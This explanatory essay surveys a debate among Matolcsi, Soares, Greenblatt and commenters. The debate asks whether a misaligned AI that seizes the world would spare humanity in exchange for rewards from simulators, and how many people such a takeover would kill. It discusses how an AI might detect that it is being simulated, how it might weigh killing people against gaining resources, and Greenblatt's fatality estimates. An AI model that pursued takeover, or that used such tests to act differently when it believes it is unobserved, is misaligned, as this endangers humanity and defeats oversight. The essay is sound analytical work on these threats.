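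No offer would persuade an AI that dismisses the argument. Matolcsi imagined such an AI refusing to give up a tangible planet for the sake of simulators it has never seen. He guessed that an AI with this attitude wouldn't manage a complicated takeover, but noted that some people are shrewd in politics and would never take an argument about simulations seriously. In the comments, he called this outcome "quite plausible".

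### AIs that reason imperfectly

Matolcsi would keep the simulations because he saw "a decent chance" that the first AI to take over would follow something like causal decision theory, which he considered very common among humans. A commenter disagreed that it is common, citing people's natural responses to threats. Both claims are about humans, so they are weak evidence of how an AI would decide.

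Soares objects that an AI with one particular flaw is no easier to build than an aligned one. This is a strong objection to any plan that requires the AI's builders to supply the flaw, but Matolcsi's plan doesn't. Survivors would reward whichever AIs respond to simulations, so the scheme helps to the extent that such AIs arise unintentionally. Nobody knows how often that would happen.

One commenter thought an AI that accepted this argument would also fall for Pascal's mugging, in which a swindler gets money by claiming a tiny chance of handing over a vast reward. The commenter expected others to exploit such an AI until it had nothing left, so it would never take over the world. A reply in the thread argued that Matolcsi's proposal isn't a mugging, because the AI gains resources in expectation. This is a good answer if the AI can distinguish honest offers from fraudulent ones, but an AI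 that reasons that well may not need the simulations.

Other commenters doubted that anyone could predict how an AI would think about these questions. One said that people are confused about how to reason when they might be in a simulation, and that they assume an AI will share their confusion and reach the same conclusion. Another compared the debate to particle physics before 2012. Physicists correctly expected to find the Higgs boson, but they also wrote thousands of papers about other new particles that should have accompanied it, and none of those turned up. Similarly, the people in the debate could be right that a superintelligence will have strange ideas but wrong about which ones.

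### Telling a simulation from reality

In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, Soares suggests one test that uses problems whose solutions are much easier to check than to find. An AI that factors certain very large numbers can conclude that a lot of computing power is available, which would suggest that it is in the real world.

Soares was discussing simulations that humans might run with today's technology. Matolcsi argues that a civilisation spread over many galaxies could run far better ones. It could interfere with the AI's sensors and even its thinking, so it could presumably supply the factors. The AI wouldn't know how much computing power existed outside its world, or whether the physics there was the same.

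Matolcsi's terms also discourage the AI from checking, since it forfeits its planets if it starts checking before it commits to sparing people. One commenter suggested that an AI could instead keep people alive until it was powerful enough to evaluate the trade, and kill them if the trade turned out to be worthless. Under Matolcsi's terms, waiting gains the AI one planet if its world is real and loses it ten if it is in a simulation, so it should still commit early when *d* is above one eleventh. A trade without simulations has no such penalty, but waiting wouldn't save the AI much, because most of what it gives up by sparing people comes early in its expansion.

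Committing early may be difficult. Matolcsi acknowledges that the AI basically has to solve alignment for itself before it can bind itself and its successors. He would give it as long as it needed, since it should solve alignment anyway before building smarter successors. But it also has to finish before it is smart enough to tell whether it is in a simulation, and an AI that can reliably bind its successors for a billion years may already be that smart.

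Some clues would remain even in a perfect simulation. Matolcsi won't create beings that never become glad to exist, so a constantly miserable AI could infer that people like him hadn't simulated it, and might then kill everyone. He thinks such an AI is unlikely and would rather accept this risk than relax the rule. An AI might also try to create a miserable being to see whether anybody stopped it, but he would count that as testing and intervene first.

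An AI could also consider how competent its makers were. If they were nowhere near solving alignment, it might conclude that no humans anywhere had solved it and that nobody was running simulations. Matolcsi would simulate some civilisations even less coordinated than ours, so that an AI with incompetent makers couldn't draw that conclusion. He also considered making simulated AIs underestimate humanity's chances, which would give a real AI that calculated a low chance less reason to trust its result. He was unsure whether tampering with the simulated AIs' minds in this way would be ethical.

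### How many people would die

An AI that accepts the trade could still kill a large part of humanity while taking over, because losing a few planets of its reward matters very little to an AI competing for the universe. Matolcsi thinks it probably wouldn't attack Papua New Guinea with nuclear weapons for no reason, but the trade wouldn't deter it from attacking the United States if that brought it closer to victory.

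Suppose killing most people would raise an AI's chance of victory by one percentage point. By holding back, the AI would give up a hundredth of the universe in expectation. If the surviving branches have 10% of the weight, then by the price formula survivors would have to give the AI 9% of everything they own to make up for that loss. Matolcsi thought people could easily raise a ten-millionth of humanity's resources, but survivors would have to give 90 times that even if the killing improved the AI's chances by only one in a million.

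In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (September 2025), Greenblatt estimates how many people would die if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power. He excludes cases where the AIs gain power through deals with humans that they then largely keep. He counts people as dead if an AI scans them into a computer against their will, unless they would accept this on reflection. Given such a takeover, he expects about half of all living people to die and puts the chance of human extinction at around 25%. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative.

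| Cause of death | Deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a large fraction die | 15% |
| A wish to kill people or alter them drastically | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if expansion doesn't cause extinction | 25% of people in expectation | 5% |

If an AI had no motive to spare people, its industry would kill them all, perhaps by boiling the oceans. But Greenblatt thinks that keeping them alive would probably delay the AIs' expansion by less than a month, and that they would lose well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach, so even a slight motive might be enough. He gives an 85% chance that there is one, either because the AI cares a little about people or because somebody else compensates it. He gives a 20% chance that a slight motive wouldn't be enough, so the chance that a motive exists and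 is sufficient is nearly 70%. He raises people's chances slightly because the motive might also be strong.

An AI with only a slight motive to save people might not do so, because it is impatient and a month's delay matters a great deal to it. Several AIs might be racing each other, so that none can risk slowing down. Or the AI might never get round to saving people, as human organisations rarely attend to tiny priorities unrelated to their main work.

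The 85% covers kindness, trade between branches, and deals with aliens, so it doesn't show how much Greenblatt expects from trade alone. A reader who replied to the Redwood Research notes estimated these separately, giving about 1% to an AI that learned to care about people in training, 1% to trade with humans in other branches, and 5–10% to deals with aliens of any kind. The reader expected that if humanity failed, it would have been so certain to fail that surviving branches would have very little to offer. Greenblatt and this reader considered much the same reasons but reached very different estimates, so neither set of numbers deserves much confidence.

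The reader also gave an example of what slight caring might mean. Suppose an AI loses 1 unit of value for each person it kills and gains 1,000 for each star it uses. Killing 8 billion people is then as bad for it as losing 8 million stars, so it would give up the solar system to keep them alive. But with 15 billion reachable galaxies of 100 billion stars each, a billionth of all reachable stars is 1.5 trillion. If sparing people meant losing that many stars, the AI would kill them despite caring about them. Trade has an advantage because survivors can adjust what they offer to match the AI's actual loss.

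Greenblatt is least sure about deaths in the takeover itself, which might kill most people or almost nobody. He expects weaker AIs to kill more, because they would find it harder to win without killing people. Failed takeover attempts could also cause many deaths. But an AI might avoid killing people because it needed human allies for a while.

His overall estimate is similar to one in an earlier comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, which put the chance that a takeover involves billions of deaths closer to 50% than 99%.

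### Life on a token share

Matolcsi mainly asks an AI to leave people alive on Earth and let the next generation grow up, have children and try to improve the planet. He thinks the AI could understand this request without anyone working out what humans ultimately value. In training, it will have learned which actions earn human approval, and in a simulation it has to predict what the simulators will reward. Leaving people alone is also easier to specify than the good future that Soares imagined humans trying to describe to a paperclipper. The AI could still misjudge what counts as leaving people alone.

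People might get less than this if the AI chose the easiest way to keep them alive. Greenblatt thinks it might destroy the biosphere and keep them in a shelter, or scan their brains and run their minds as programs. Running these programs might take only a trillionth of its resources. One commenter suggested that an AI could move everyone to a trillion-ton space station, dismantle the Earth, and give them a rebuilt planet a few thousand years later.

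Soares considered the possibility of people living as programs on a small asteroid for a few million subjective years. He worried that the programs might immediately give everyone exactly what they wished for, and that most people would quickly go mad. When people ask what to expect after an AI takeover, his main answer is "oblivion".

Another, more hopeful commenter thought a trade could eventually give humans control of the whole solar system. In this commenter's view, most of what humanity offered would go towards preventing the early killing and compensating the AI for delay, so including the other planets would require offering little more. Even then, people would have no say over anything beyond the solar system, and under Matolcsi's terms the AI would still police dangerous technology on Earth.

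### Why takeover would still be a disaster

Matolcsi says that keeping the Earth but losing the rest of the reachable universe would be a "huge tragedy" for anyone who thinks that more resources allow more good lives. He doesn't want his proposal to make people complacent about alignment.

One commenter objected to describing a takeover mainly by the number of people it might kill. A few billion deaths would undo a few decades of population growth, whereas losing control of the future would affect everyone who might ever live. Trade between branches can't make up for this, because anything humans gain in doomed branches comes out of what they have in surviving ones. The commenter thought trade might multiply the benefits of solving alignment but wouldn't change which outcomes people should prefer.

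Another participant thought a takeover would be worse than human extinction in a pandemic. After a pandemic, other primates or similar animals would probably evolve into a new civilisation, and the participant would rather leave the future to it than to a misaligned AI. But the participant doubted that most people would find it extremely bad for an AI to take the stars if humans kept the solar system. The participant suggested comparing a takeover to conquest by hostile aliens whose values humans might not recognise.

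They also disagreed about what to tell the public. Matolcsi wanted people to stop claiming a chance above 80% that AI would kill literally everyone, unless they could explain what was wrong with his argument. Soares was often willing to add that aliens might buy the victims' stored minds, but didn't think every warning needed this qualification. He compared it to having to add "unless anthropic immortality is real" (the idea that nobody ever experiences their own death) when telling people that a seatbelt makes them less likely to die in a crash.

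Greenblatt doubts that the exact chance of extinction after an AI takeover should affect anyone's decisions much. He writes that humans would lose power and the future would probably be much worse whether that chance is 10% or 90%.
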